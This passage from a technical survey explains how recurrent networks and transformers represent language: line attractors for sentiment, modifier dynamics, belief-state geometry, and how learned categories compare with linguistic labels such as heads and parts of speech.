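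The eigenvectors of J_rec are directions that it only stretches or shrinks. After k steps, a contribution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has shrunk to λ^k times its original size. The time constant, τ = |1/ln|λ||, is the number of steps the contribution takes to fall to about 37% of that size. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of about 9.5 words, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. Near a line attractor, one eigenvalue is very close to 1 and the others are smaller. In the invented network, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5.

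### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used four architectures (simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and a related gated design) and three sets of reviews.

The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. The activity of its individual units looked inscrutable, but two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variation in its hidden states. The hidden states of an untrained LSTM varied along many more directions.

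To find fixed points, the researchers started from states the network had visited and adjusted each one until the network's update barely changed it. This gave about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay close to a single curve. The curve ran in the direction the output layer uses to separate positive from negative reviews.

At these points, the slowest direction of the linearised network had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100. The average review had about 175 words, so few directions could carry information from the beginning of a review to its end. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite ways along the slowest direction, and neutral words hardly moved it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the network essentially counts positive and negative words.

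They found nearly the same mechanism in all the architectures and datasets, although one simple recurrent network also had an unstable oscillation. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that when there are more than two categories, the attractors for N categories form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three.

The linearised LSTM predicted a single step with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised model classified reviews much less accurately than the original LSTM. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the original, so the problem was the approximation rather than linear models in general.

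Word counting also does not fully explain the networks' accuracy. A bag-of-words model, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order, classified 93.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.8% for the GRU. But on IMDB film reviews, the same kind of model reached 88.5% and beat all four networks. The line attractor may therefore describe almost everything useful that the IMDB networks do, while the gated networks trained on Yelp also learned something about word order.

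### How "not" changes the words after it

The invented network can handle "not good" with one change to its first unit:

$$a_t = a_{t-1} + (1 - 2b_{t-1})\,v(x_t)$$

"Not" sets b to 1 and leaves a unchanged. If "good" comes immediately afterwards, it lowers a by 1 instead of raising it. One word later, b has fallen to 0.5 and "good" would have no effect. After another word, "good" would raise a by 0.5. "Not" moves the state off the line, and the next words have different effects until the state returns to it.

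Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found this kind of mechanism in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Without starting from a list of negative words, they measured how much J_inp changed after the network processed each of the 10,000 most common words. This change shows how much a word alters the effect of what comes next. Words with large values included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely".

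Words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the network's state off the line attractor, and it returned over 5 to 10 steps. Two dimensions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where the words pushed it. Negative words such as "not" and "never" lay on one side of this plane, and intensifiers such as "extremely" on the other. The average time constants in the two dimensions were 2.6 and 4.3 words. A plot of the top two principal components of the network's states would have shown the line attractor but not these movements.

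To test whether the network used the plane, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed that part of the state at every step. The network could still add up positive and negative words, but it no longer handled modifiers correctly, and its accuracy fell significantly. Removing a random plane had a negligible effect.

They also found that the network's starting state had a large component in the plane. This made the state act like the word "extremely", giving extra weight to the first words of a review. With this component removed, the network classified only 68 fewer test reviews correctly, or 0.17%. Words near the end also counted for more because their initial effect, which was larger than their lasting one, had no time to fade.

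Finally, the researchers built the mechanism into the bag-of-words model. They gave it 400 modifiers whose effects fade over the following words, and let the beginning and end of a review modify nearby words too. Its accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap with the GRU's 95.84%. This shows that the description contains nearly enough information to match the GRU's accuracy, although the two models may make different errors. The simple recurrent network had no clear plane of this kind and hardly responded to modifiers.

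### Tracing earlier words in the state

The eigenvalues above describe memory near one fixed point. Verwimp and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, instead measured how a small change to a word's vector affects the state k words later. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product of the changes at each step:

$$G_k = \frac{\partial h_{t+k}}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial h_{t+k}}{\partial h_{t+k-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

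Singular value decomposition then finds directions in the space of word vectors and the factor by which each is stretched or shrunk in the later state. The larger the factor, the more of that direction remains, and almost nothing remains when the factor is near zero.

In the invented network, let v and n be the two coordinates of each word vector. If the state starts on the line and k neutral words follow, the factors are 1 for v and 0.5^k for n. After five neutral words, the network keeps the full effect of "good" but only about 3% of the direct effect of "not" on b.

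Verwimp and colleagues applied this method to LSTM language models to study how long the models retain information about different classes of words. Researchers can also choose a direction that represents a property, such as the average difference between plural and singular nouns, and check whether it lies among the surviving directions. This uses a linguistic label, but only after the gradient has been used to find those directions. However, the gradient describes the effects of very small changes, and it may not predict the effect of a change as large as replacing "keys" with "key".

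Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, separated the state into contributions from short sequences of words. For a simple recurrent network, the idea follows from a linear approximation to the effect of the previous state:

$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

with g(x) = tanh(Wx) and A(x) = diag(1 − tanh²(Wx)) U. Applying the same approximation to h_{t−1} and then to earlier states gives

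$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,g(x_{t-1}) + A(x_t)A(x_{t-1})\,g(x_{t-2}) + \cdots$$

The first term depends on the latest word, the next on the last two words and their order, and so on. For "not good", the two-word term is A(good) g(not), which can lower a sentiment score that "good" alone would raise. Sun and Lu found that these terms in trained networks could capture negation and intensification. They also tested models built only from such terms on sentiment analysis and language modelling.

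The approximation is good only when the previous state has a small effect inside the tanh. Units that hold a value near 1 or −1 for many words may not satisfy this condition.

### Predictive states

A sentiment network only has to give an answer at the end, but a language model has to predict every word. What it needs to remember therefore depends on the probabilities of all possible continuations. Two prefixes u and v belong to the same predictive state if

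$$P(w \mid u) = P(w \mid v) \quad \text{for every continuation } w$$

This definition of equivalent prefixes is the one used for automata, with probabilities in place of acceptance. As before, a perfect network must represent non-equivalent prefixes with different states, but it may also use different states for equivalent ones.

Two prefixes can give the same prediction for the next symbol and still need separate states, because their predictions for later symbols differ. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. Suppose an observer who doesn't know where the cycle began reads either 01 or 10. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After 01, the next digit must be the random one, so the digit after that is certainly 0. After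 10, the digit after next is 0 only a quarter of the time.

### Attachments that a predictor can ignore

In a toy language with sentences such as "keys to cabinet on table are", a noun comes first, followed by any number of prepositional phrases and then a verb that agrees with the first noun. After every noun, the next word is a preposition with probability 1/4 and the verb with probability 3/4. The choice of later nouns and prepositions doesn't depend on anything earlier.

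Between the first word and the verb, there are only four predictive states:

| Subject | Noun due? | Example prefix | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | No | key to cabinets | Preposition or singular verb |
| Plural | No | keys to cabinet on table | Preposition or plural verb |
| Singular | Yes | key to | Any noun |
| Plural | Yes | keys to | Any noun |

The last two states make the same prediction for the next word, but the network has to keep them apart because the verb will differ.

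A parser has much more to decide, because a phrase can often attach to more than one noun. In the earlier example, "keys to cabinet on table", "on table" can attach to either noun, which gives two trees. Adding "in hall" gives five. If "on table" belongs to "keys", the new phrase can attach to "keys" or "table", and if "on table" belongs to "cabinet", the new phrase can attach to any of the three nouns. Four phrases allow 14 trees, and ten allow 16,796. None of these choices affects any later word, so a network can predict the language perfectly without representing attachment.

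The result depends on the probabilities as well as on which strings are possible. Suppose a probabilistic grammar generates the same strings by expanding a noun phrase into a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase with probability 1/4, and into a single noun otherwise. The probability of another preposition is then 25% after the first noun, about 44% after one complete prepositional phrase and about 52% after two. The probability rises because longer strings have more possible parse trees. An ideal predictor would need to count the prepositional phrases but still wouldn't need to know where each one attaches.

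Tracking attachment is more likely to help a network predict English. For example, if "on" follows some nouns more often than others, tracking which nouns can still take a modifier may improve the network's predictions.

### Belief states

In the toy language, the first word reveals the subject's number. In many other processes the relevant information is never fully visible, so an ideal predictor can only assign probabilities to the possibilities. A hidden Markov model describes such a process. It moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. (Its hidden states belong to the process that generates the data and are separate from the hidden state of a network.)

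For each symbol x, the matrix T^(x) contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from state i to state j:

$$T^{(x)}_{ij} = P(x,\ \text{next state } j \mid \text{current state } i)$$

The belief state is a row vector η with the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After the next symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

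where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new belief add up to 1.

Suppose a process has hidden states A and B and stays in its current state 90% of the time. In A it emits the letter a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, and in B these probabilities are reversed. Then

$$T^{(a)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(b)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}$$

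Starting from (0.5, 0.5), reading "a" gives (0.37, 0.13) before division. The sum is 0.5, so the new belief is (0.74, 0.26). Other prefixes give:

| Prefix | Belief in A | Belief in B | Probability that "a" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| aa | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| ab | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| ba | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The prefixes "ab" and "ba" contain the same letters but lead to different beliefs, because the latest letter is stronger evidence of the current state. Longer prefixes keep producing new beliefs, so a process with two hidden states can have infinitely many belief states. With two hidden states, all the beliefs lie on a line segment, and with three they lie in a triangle.

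### Belief states in trained networks

A recurrent network could in principle carry out this update directly, since it also computes a new state from the old state and a symbol. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested whether the states of trained networks match the beliefs. They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers to predict the next symbol of artificial processes, and used linear regression to map the activity of all layers to the exact belief after each prefix.

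One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about them, expressed as probabilities, form a fractal inside a triangle. The mapped states of the LSTM reproduced this fractal. The other two processes have no hidden Markov model with finitely many states, but a vector with a few coordinates is still enough to predict them exactly. The vector is updated with the same formula, except that the matrix entries need not be probabilities. One of these vectors describes a single quantum bit, which explains the paper's title, though the networks use ordinary arithmetic.

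For every pair of prefixes, the researchers compared the angle between the two exact beliefs with the angle between the two mapped network states. In both LSTMs and transformers, the match was almost perfect for all three processes (R² between 0.99 and 1.00). For the two processes without a finite hidden Markov model, an approximation based on the last three symbols fit much worse (R² between 0.36 and 0.56). Untrained networks also fit poorly, so training produced the pattern.

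This is good evidence about how the states are arranged, but for two of the three processes, a network that only predicted the next symbol well could show much of the same pattern. *Transformers learn factored representations*, by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), points out that beliefs in Mess3 and in the quantum-bit process correspond one to one to next-symbol probabilities. The same is true of the two-state example above, where the belief in A is (p − 0.2)/0.6 if p is the probability of "a". The output layer already ties these probabilities to linear functions of the top layer's state, as in the choice between "are" and "is".

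Shai, Marzen and colleagues ran a stricter test on a transformer. Their process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's states matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all layers, not in the last layer alone.

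A transformer can discard such distinctions in its last layer because later positions can still use its lower layers. A recurrent network has to keep these distinctions somewhere in its full state, though not necessarily in the geometry of the beliefs.

Transformers have to build the beliefs differently. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention adds up separate contributions from earlier symbols and produces a different fractal. The next part of the layer turns this fractal into a pattern close to that of the beliefs.

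Interventions can test whether a network uses these beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six large language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. For each combination of language model and process, the best probe recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. The researchers then altered the part of the activity that the probe had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as before when they set it to match the correct belief, but became much worse when they set it to match an unrelated one. The LSTM results of Riechers and colleagues come from regression, so an equivalent test on recurrent networks would strengthen those results.

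*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) studied recurrent networks trained to choose actions in environments they could only partly observe. It measured the mutual information between the networks' hidden states and beliefs about the environment. During training, this information increased for variables that mattered for choosing actions and decreased for irrelevant ones, so these networks, like the sentiment networks, retained what their task required.

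When a process consists of independent parts, a network can keep a separate belief about each. *Transformers learn factored representations* describes transformers trained on five independent processes running in parallel. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only 10. The transformers' activity settled into about 10 dimensions. A language model might store whether the subject is singular or plural separately from whether a quotation is still open, though text rarely divides into fully independent parts.

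### What these descriptions leave out

A functional description can be exact and still explain very little. For example, the network's weights determine how every state affects every later state and output, but a reader can't tell from a list of millions of weights what the network has learned.

Predictive states have the same problem when applied to English. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the drawer" are both followed by plural verbs, but later words such as "wood" or "socks" will have slightly different probabilities, so strictly the two prefixes belong to different predictive states. By this definition, almost every English prefix would need its own state, and the description would amount to a list of prefixes. To shorten it, researchers have to group prefixes with similar enough continuations, and the grouping depends on which differences they decide to ignore.

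Some processes are also hard to summarise briefly. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) described the states of small transformers as mixtures of vectors, one for each process that might have generated the sequence, with weights that approximated the probability of each process. The description worked for dice rolls and simple Markov chains but failed when they hid a string of balanced brackets among random symbols, because no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to summarise the history of the brackets.

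Computing belief states requires a known hidden Markov model, which researchers have for artificial data but not for English. Even if a network's states match the belief states perfectly, the model's hidden states don't have meaningful names. A belief of (0.74, 0.26) over hidden states A and B determines the probability of every continuation, but A and B could stand for two topics, two speakers or nothing that a person would recognise.

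The line attractor can be interpreted largely because its two ends correspond to the task's own labels. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also used a separate bag-of-words classifier to decide which words counted as positive, negative or neutral. In the later study, the search for modifiers used no such labels, but the researchers relied on their own knowledge of English to recognise "not" and "never" as negative words and "very" as an intensifier. The same search also returned "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". "Zero" and "five" changed the effect of "stars", as expected in reviews that give star ratings.

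## When linguistic and functional descriptions disagree

In the sentiment network described above, "not" and "poisoning" both change the effect of later words, but no part-of-speech tag covers both. Linguistic and functional descriptions can disagree like this for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. If a label matches the network's behavior only because it coincides with a simpler cue, the researcher needs better test sentences. If the network responds one word after the labeled word, the researcher needs to shift the label instead of changing the sentences.

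It is worth ruling out errors in the labels first, since automatic taggers and parsers make many. If the labels are correct, six causes remain:

| Cause | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label coincides with a simpler cue | The label and the cue have almost the same values in the data | Use inputs on which they differ | Describe the network by whichever one it follows |
| The label is finer or coarser than the network's distinction | States with different labels overlap, or states with one label form separate groups | Exchange states within and across labels | Merge or split the labels and check them on new data |
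| The network doesn't use the property | A probe succeeds, but the output doesn't depend on what it reads | Remove or change the information in the state | Claim only that the state contains the property |
| The network uses a quantity that no grammar names | No label fits well, although the network does its task well | Build a simple model from the proposed quantity and compare it with the network | Define the quantity by its effects |
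| Units and categories don't correspond one to one | Most of a unit's words fit the category, but the unit misses most of the category, or the reverse | Measure both shares, then ablate units in groups | Describe groups of units or directions |
| The label falls on a different word | The score is low at the labelled word and higher at a neighbouring one | Shift the labels by one or more words | Report the shift, or compute the label from the prefix |

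### Simpler cues and unused information

A label can fit a network only because a simpler cue has nearly the same values in the data, as when units trained to detect a depth of 4 detected the character "4" instead. Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, describes an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni that reduces the problem to its essentials. They trained networks on just four examples:

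```
aabaa → b
bbabb → a
aaaaa → a
bbbbb → b
```

In the training examples, the output is always both the middle character and the third character. The new string `aaabaaa` distinguishes the two rules because its middle character is b and its third is a. LSTMs with attention and transformers strongly preferred the middle character, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks strongly preferred the third.

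The training objective, as well as the architecture, affects which rule a network learns. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) cite a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues in which recurrent networks learned to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order, although English requires one based on structure. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a different training objective, and their language models learned the structural rule. When the data fit two rules, researchers have to test each network separately to see which one it learned.

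Showing that a network doesn't use a property is harder. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Artur Kulmizev and Joakim Nivre discuss an experiment by Glavaš and Vulić, who trained the transformers BERT and RoBERTa as parsers before training them on language-understanding tasks. The models became almost as good as the best parsers, so their states must have contained the syntax trees. Yet the parser training hardly improved their performance on the later tasks. Perhaps the tasks don't require trees, or perhaps the models already had all the syntax they could use. Removing the tree information and measuring any loss of accuracy would help to decide between these explanations.

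Decoding a tree can also require little from the network. Kulmizev and Nivre report that Sinha and colleagues trained transformers on text with shuffled words, and a probe still recovered dependency trees with considerable accuracy, even from a baseline model trained on randomly resampled words. Many dependency links are predictable from the words alone. For example, "the" nearly always depends on a noun.

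### Quantities without a grammatical name

A network might also divide sentences into groups of words that are not constituents in any grammar. In *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, Zhang and Nie (2020) looked for such groups in LSTMs with 50 or 500 hidden units, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used contextual decomposition, described earlier, to measure how much each word contributed to the classification. Starting from the word with the largest contribution, they repeatedly merged words with their neighbours until the whole sentence formed a tree.

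These trees had little in common with a parser's. On a scale where 100 means identical, the overlap was 29.7 for the smaller LSTM and 30.2 for the larger one, compared with 27.6 for random trees. The smaller LSTM's trees were closer to trees that always branch left (36.9), as one might expect of a network that reads left to right.

The poor match between the trees extracted from the LSTMs and the parser's trees is weak evidence that the LSTMs learned an unfamiliar grammar. Zhang and Nie also trained a recursive network, which combines word vectors in the order given by a tree, on both kinds of tree. It classified 74.5% of sentences correctly with the parser's trees, but only 60.4% and 53.6% with the LSTMs' trees. The LSTMs themselves had reached 82.2% and 85.3%, though on a test set that included longer sentences. Zhang and Nie conclude that the extracted trees are not equivalent to what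 the LSTMs compute. The poor match may therefore reflect a failure of the extraction method, or a task that depends little on syntax.

The running total of positive and negative words, described in the previous section, is a better example of a quantity without a grammatical name. A simple model built around it came very close to the GRU's accuracy, while the trees failed the same kind of test.

### Networks with phrase structure built in

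Comparing a network's categories with a linguist's is easier if the network has to form phrases. Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, designed a model that generates a sentence and its tree together. It has three kinds of action: open a phrase of a given type, generate a word, and close the current phrase. For "The hungry cat meows", leaving out the full stop, it proceeds as follows:

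```
Action             Stack afterwards
open S             (S
open NP            (S (NP
generate The       (S (NP The
generate hungry    (S (NP The hungry
generate cat       (S (NP The hungry cat
close              (S [NP The hungry cat]
open VP            (S [NP The hungry cat] (VP
generate meows     (S [NP The hungry cat] (VP meows
close              (S [NP The hungry cat] [VP meows]
close              [S [NP The hungry cat] [VP meows]]
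```

When a phrase closes, an LSTM reads its parts in both directions and replaces them on the stack with a single vector. The model is trained on treebank trees, which give the boundaries and types of phrases, but it has to learn how to represent the phrases and which action to take next.

This procedure makes timing problems easy to see. The model opens the noun phrase before generating "The" and closes it between "cat" and "meows", but a hypothesis function has only one value per word. An ordinary left-to-right network also can't determine after "cat" whether the noun phrase is complete, since the sentence might continue "The hungry cat owners". Suppose a unit in such a network turns on at "meows", when the phrase is clearly over. The label "last word of a noun phrase" gives 0010 and the unit gives 0001, so their correlation is −0.33. Shifting the label one word later raises the correlation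 to 1. Researchers who try several shifts should confirm the best one on new sentences.

*What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?* (Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016) examines what these models learn about phrases. The original model keeps a stack, a list of the words generated and a list of past actions. The stack is redundant in principle, because the tree can be reconstructed from the two lists. But removing the stack raised perplexity from 105.2 to 113.1, almost the same as an ordinary LSTM's 113.4, while a version with only the stack did best, at 101.2. Because only the stack combines each phrase into one vector, Kuncoro and colleagues attribute most of the difference to this step. The two lists contain all the information about the tree, but evidently not in a form the network can use well.

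### Learned heads and phrase types

Most syntactic theories give a phrase a head, the word that largely determines its properties. To see whether the network learned heads, Kuncoro and colleagues represented each phrase as a weighted average of its parts. If c_i is the vector for part i and a_i its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then

$$m = \sum_i a_i c_i, \qquad c = g \odot t + (1-g) \odot m$$

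where t is a vector for the phrase type and the gate g sets how much of each coordinate comes from t. A phrase with one clear head should have one weight near 1. These examples come from the Penn Treebank's test sentences:

| Phrase | Weights |
|---|---|
| the final hour | the 0.00, final 0.18, hour 0.81 |
| of + noun phrase | of 0.97, noun phrase 0.03 |
| handle + noun phrase | handle 0.09, noun phrase 0.91 |
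| were + n't + verb phrase | were 0.77, n't 0.22, verb phrase 0.01 |
| noun phrase + and + noun phrase | 0.01, and 0.98, 0.01 |

The weights for simple noun phrases agree with standard head rules, which are hand-written rules for choosing the head of each phrase. The weights for "handle" and its object disagree with these rules, which always choose the verb. The preposition "of" and the auxiliary "were" get most of the weight in their phrases. This is closer to Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, which favours function words as heads, than to Universal Dependencies.

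Kuncoro and colleagues then treated the part with the largest weight as the head and converted every tree into dependencies. The heads matched those assigned by Michael Collins's rules for only 49.8% of words, and those assigned by the Stanford rules for 40.4%. Disagreements with Collins's rules varied widely by word class, affecting about 90% of verbs, 50% of nouns, 30% of determiners and 6% of particles.

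The overall percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement, because choosing a different head for one phrase can change the heads of several words. In "they handle cases", the usual rules attach "they" and "cases" to "handle", which is the root. If "cases" is the head of the verb phrase instead, and the verb phrase is still the head of the sentence, then "they" and "handle" attach to "cases", which becomes the root. All three words have a different head, although the two analyses disagree about only one phrase.

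Kuncoro and colleagues don't explain why the network gives more weight to objects than to verbs, but the reason might be what it has to predict. By the time a verb phrase closes, the network has already generated the verb and its object, so the phrase's vector is only needed to predict what follows. Linguists also use the head to explain how the phrase was built, including which objects the verb allows. One could test this account by replacing a verb phrase's vector with one from a phrase that shares either its verb or its object, and comparing the effects on later predictions. The test would also address a weakness of the weights, which don't reflect the size of each vector. A part with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its vector is large.

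Another version of the network was trained on trees without phrase types. Its accuracy in finding phrase boundaries fell only from 94.2% to 93.5%. Its phrase vectors still largely separated into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on, but prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses overlapped. Phrases beginning with words such as "for", "at" or "by" were close together whichever type the treebank assigned them. Phrases with "of" and clauses with "because" formed separate clusters.

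The treebank's labels therefore separate "by" phrases that this network represents similarly, and group "of" phrases with others that it represents differently. Grouping phrases by their introductory word would describe the network better. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of 40 phrases, and such plots can distort distances, so swapping vectors within and across the proposed groups would help check this.

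### Learned roles in a question-answering network

Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2018), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, gave their network no trees or grammatical labels. For each word, it chooses from 100 symbols and 20 roles, which have no meaning before training. If s_t is the vector of the chosen symbol and r_t that of the role, the network represents the word by their tensor product, a table containing every coordinate of one multiplied by every coordinate of the other:

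$$v_t = s_t\, r_t^{\top}$$

The network is recurrent because its choice of symbol and role for each word depends on both the word and the previous table v_{t−1}. It can choose a mixture of symbols or roles, but a penalty during training pushes it towards one of each. Palangi and colleagues expected symbols to correspond to word meanings and roles to grammatical functions.

They trained the network to find answers to questions in Wikipedia passages. It scored 76.3 on the standard measure, while a similar model with ordinary LSTMs scored 76.8, and they conclude that interpretability need not reduce performance. But the version that scored 76.3 had 600 symbols and 100 roles, and they interpreted the smaller version.

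Some roles matched grammatical categories, but to very different degrees:

| Role | Interpretation | Share of the role's words that fit | Share of the category that has the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Determiner | 96% | 70% of "a", "an" and "the" |
| 17 | Verb or adjective | 82% | 4% of verbs |

Role 17 shows why researchers need to measure both what share of a role's words belong to a part of speech and what share of that part of speech has the role. Most of Role 17's words are verbs or adjectives. Palangi and colleagues suggest that it represents predicates, since "runs" and "tall" both say something about a person. But 96% of verbs don't have this role, so it can't be the network's general representation of predicates.

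Other matches may only reflect word forms. Palangi and colleagues interpret role 10, which completely separated "area" from "areas", as marking plurals, and role 6 as marking subjects. Role 6 was strong for 111 of 124 occurrences of "he" and all 77 of "they", but for only one of 27 occurrences of "him" and none of the 34 of "them". But "he" and "him" are different words, so a role that depended only on the word would give the same result. A better test would use nouns such as "dog", which have the same form whether they are subjects or objects.

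### Were the discrepancies in the network's favour?

Palangi and colleagues also compared the roles with the output of a widely used part-of-speech tagger from Stanford and judged several discrepancies to be "in the model's favor". Their main example is the name of the television series *Doctor Who*. In "the first Doctor Who serial", it is a proper noun. In a question about what "the first Doctor Who" sees, it is a common noun, because there have been several Doctors. They take role 7 to mark the common noun. The last column below adds a rule that always chooses "proper noun":

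| Correct analysis | Occurrences | Tagger's errors | Network's errors | Rule's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common noun | 18 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| Proper noun | 167 | 37 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 185 | 46 | 7 | 18 |

The network and the rule, which ignores context, both made far fewer errors than the tagger, so most of the network's advantage comes from the tagger's poor performance on this name. The best evidence that the network distinguishes the two uses is that it correctly identified 13 of the 18 common nouns. These counts are uncertain, because the paper elsewhere mentions 19 common-noun cases of a single type.

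The network also can't have distinguished the two uses in the way a linguist would. In "the first Doctor Who serial", the word "serial" shows that the name is part of a longer noun phrase. The roles come from the part of the network that reads from left to right, so they can't depend on later words. Earlier words in the questions must have indicated the use often enough. Palangi and colleagues interpret role 7 only for this name, and it is easier to find a good match for one name when there are 20 roles to choose from.

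Another of their examples is even weaker. The tagger labelled "Doctor" as a verb in four of five occurrences of "to Doctor Who", while the network never gave it role 17. But only 4% of verbs have role 17, so even if "Doctor" were a verb in all five places, the probability that none of them would have the role is about 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82, assuming the occurrences are independent.

The judgement is right in a narrow sense, since the network avoided many of the tagger's mistakes. However, Palangi and colleagues identified those mistakes using the ordinary distinction between common and proper nouns. So the discrepancies are evidence against the tagger's labels, but they don't suggest that the network has better categories than linguists do.

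A more promising result links a symbol to the network's answers. When asked what genre of show *Doctor Who* is, the network gave "Who" the symbol it normally uses for the question word and answered "Time Lord", as if the question had been about a person. Palangi and colleagues found four errors of this type. Changing the symbol and checking whether the answer changes would show whether the symbol caused the error.

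### The dispute over linguistic vocabulary

Researchers disagree about how much such mismatches count against linguistic labels. In *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2024) defend the labels on practical grounds. They imagine a field that developed the same language models with only a cursory understanding of language. Many of its systems might look similar, but its researchers would have no corpora annotated for grammar, would find it harder to form and test hypotheses about the models, and would lack words for many of the patterns they observed.

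Futrell and Mahowald go further, arguing that in practice anyone who wants to understand how language works in a brain or a model has to use the constructs of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them". They see the alternative as pessimism, and cite AI researchers who suspect that no explanation of a large network could be short enough for people to understand. They offer linguistics as a counterexample because it has found compact descriptions of very complex behaviour. They accept that models' parses can be wrong and needn't match any particular theory.

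The recurrent neural network grammars partly support this view. The standard head rules failed for verb phrases, but Kuncoro and colleagues needed the concept of a head to discover and describe the failure. "Phrases grouped by their introductory word" is likewise a linguistic description, though not a treebank category. The sentiment network's running total is harder to reconcile with this view because grammatical theory does little to explain it.

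The main objection is that linguistic labels impose the observer's scheme on the network. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Lupyan's commentary on an article by Futrell and Mahowald, calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge models by how closely they follow one theory of language. The commentary is about how useful models are for linguistics, but the worry also applies to interpreting hidden states. A probe trained on 46 part-of-speech tags always returns one of those 46, even if the network groups words differently. Kolen's more general version of the objection is that the observer's choices can determine which automaton appears in a network.

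The objection is weaker when a label could have failed the test. Kuncoro and colleagues' method did not force the weights to agree with the head rules, and for verb phrases they didn't. The observer's scheme still had some influence, because the network learned from treebank trees that determined what counted as a phrase.

Baroni proposes treating networks as linguistic theories. An untrained architecture corresponds to a general theory that allows many possible grammars, and a trained network is one grammar, which predicts the sentences that speakers will accept. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment, different architectures generalized differently from the same four examples, which supports this view by showing that architectures have built-in biases. On this view, a mismatch between a network and a treebank is a disagreement between two theories, which can be settled by the behaviour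 of speakers but not by the treebank. Baroni's example is a prediction about nested sentences that he and his colleagues derived from an LSTM's number units and tested on Italian speakers.

Baroni also identifies two obstacles. First, researchers rarely commit to an architecture for linguistic reasons. At the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, 12 of 13 relevant papers studied LSTMs. In 2020, all nine relevant papers studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Second, researchers seldom understand a network's mechanism well enough to derive new predictions from it. The work on number units took about four years, and by then many in the field considered LSTMs obsolete.

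Another difficulty is that a trained network can make correct predictions without explaining them. Futrell and Mahowald don't think language models replace linguistic theories. Baroni leaves open whether the right theory would be the network itself or something more abstract. He suggests it might be a symbolic theory without trees, based on storing and retrieving information as gates and attention do. The number units in LSTMs are an obvious place to start, because an account of how they store grammatical number, protect it and use it at the verb is already close to such a theory.

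Kulmizev and Nivre argue that many claims about syntax in networks are too vague to evaluate. They distinguish syntactic structure from the coding properties that express it, such as word order, function words and inflection. The Finnish sentence "koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta" is similar in structure to its English translation, "the dog chased the cat from the room", but English marks the subject by its position before the verb, while Finnish marks it by case and allows the words in any order. A unit that responds to nouns before the verb might therefore appear to represent subjects in English but would fail to identify them reliably in Finnish. A researcher who reports that a unit "represents the subject" should specify whether it responds to the structure or to one of the coding properties.

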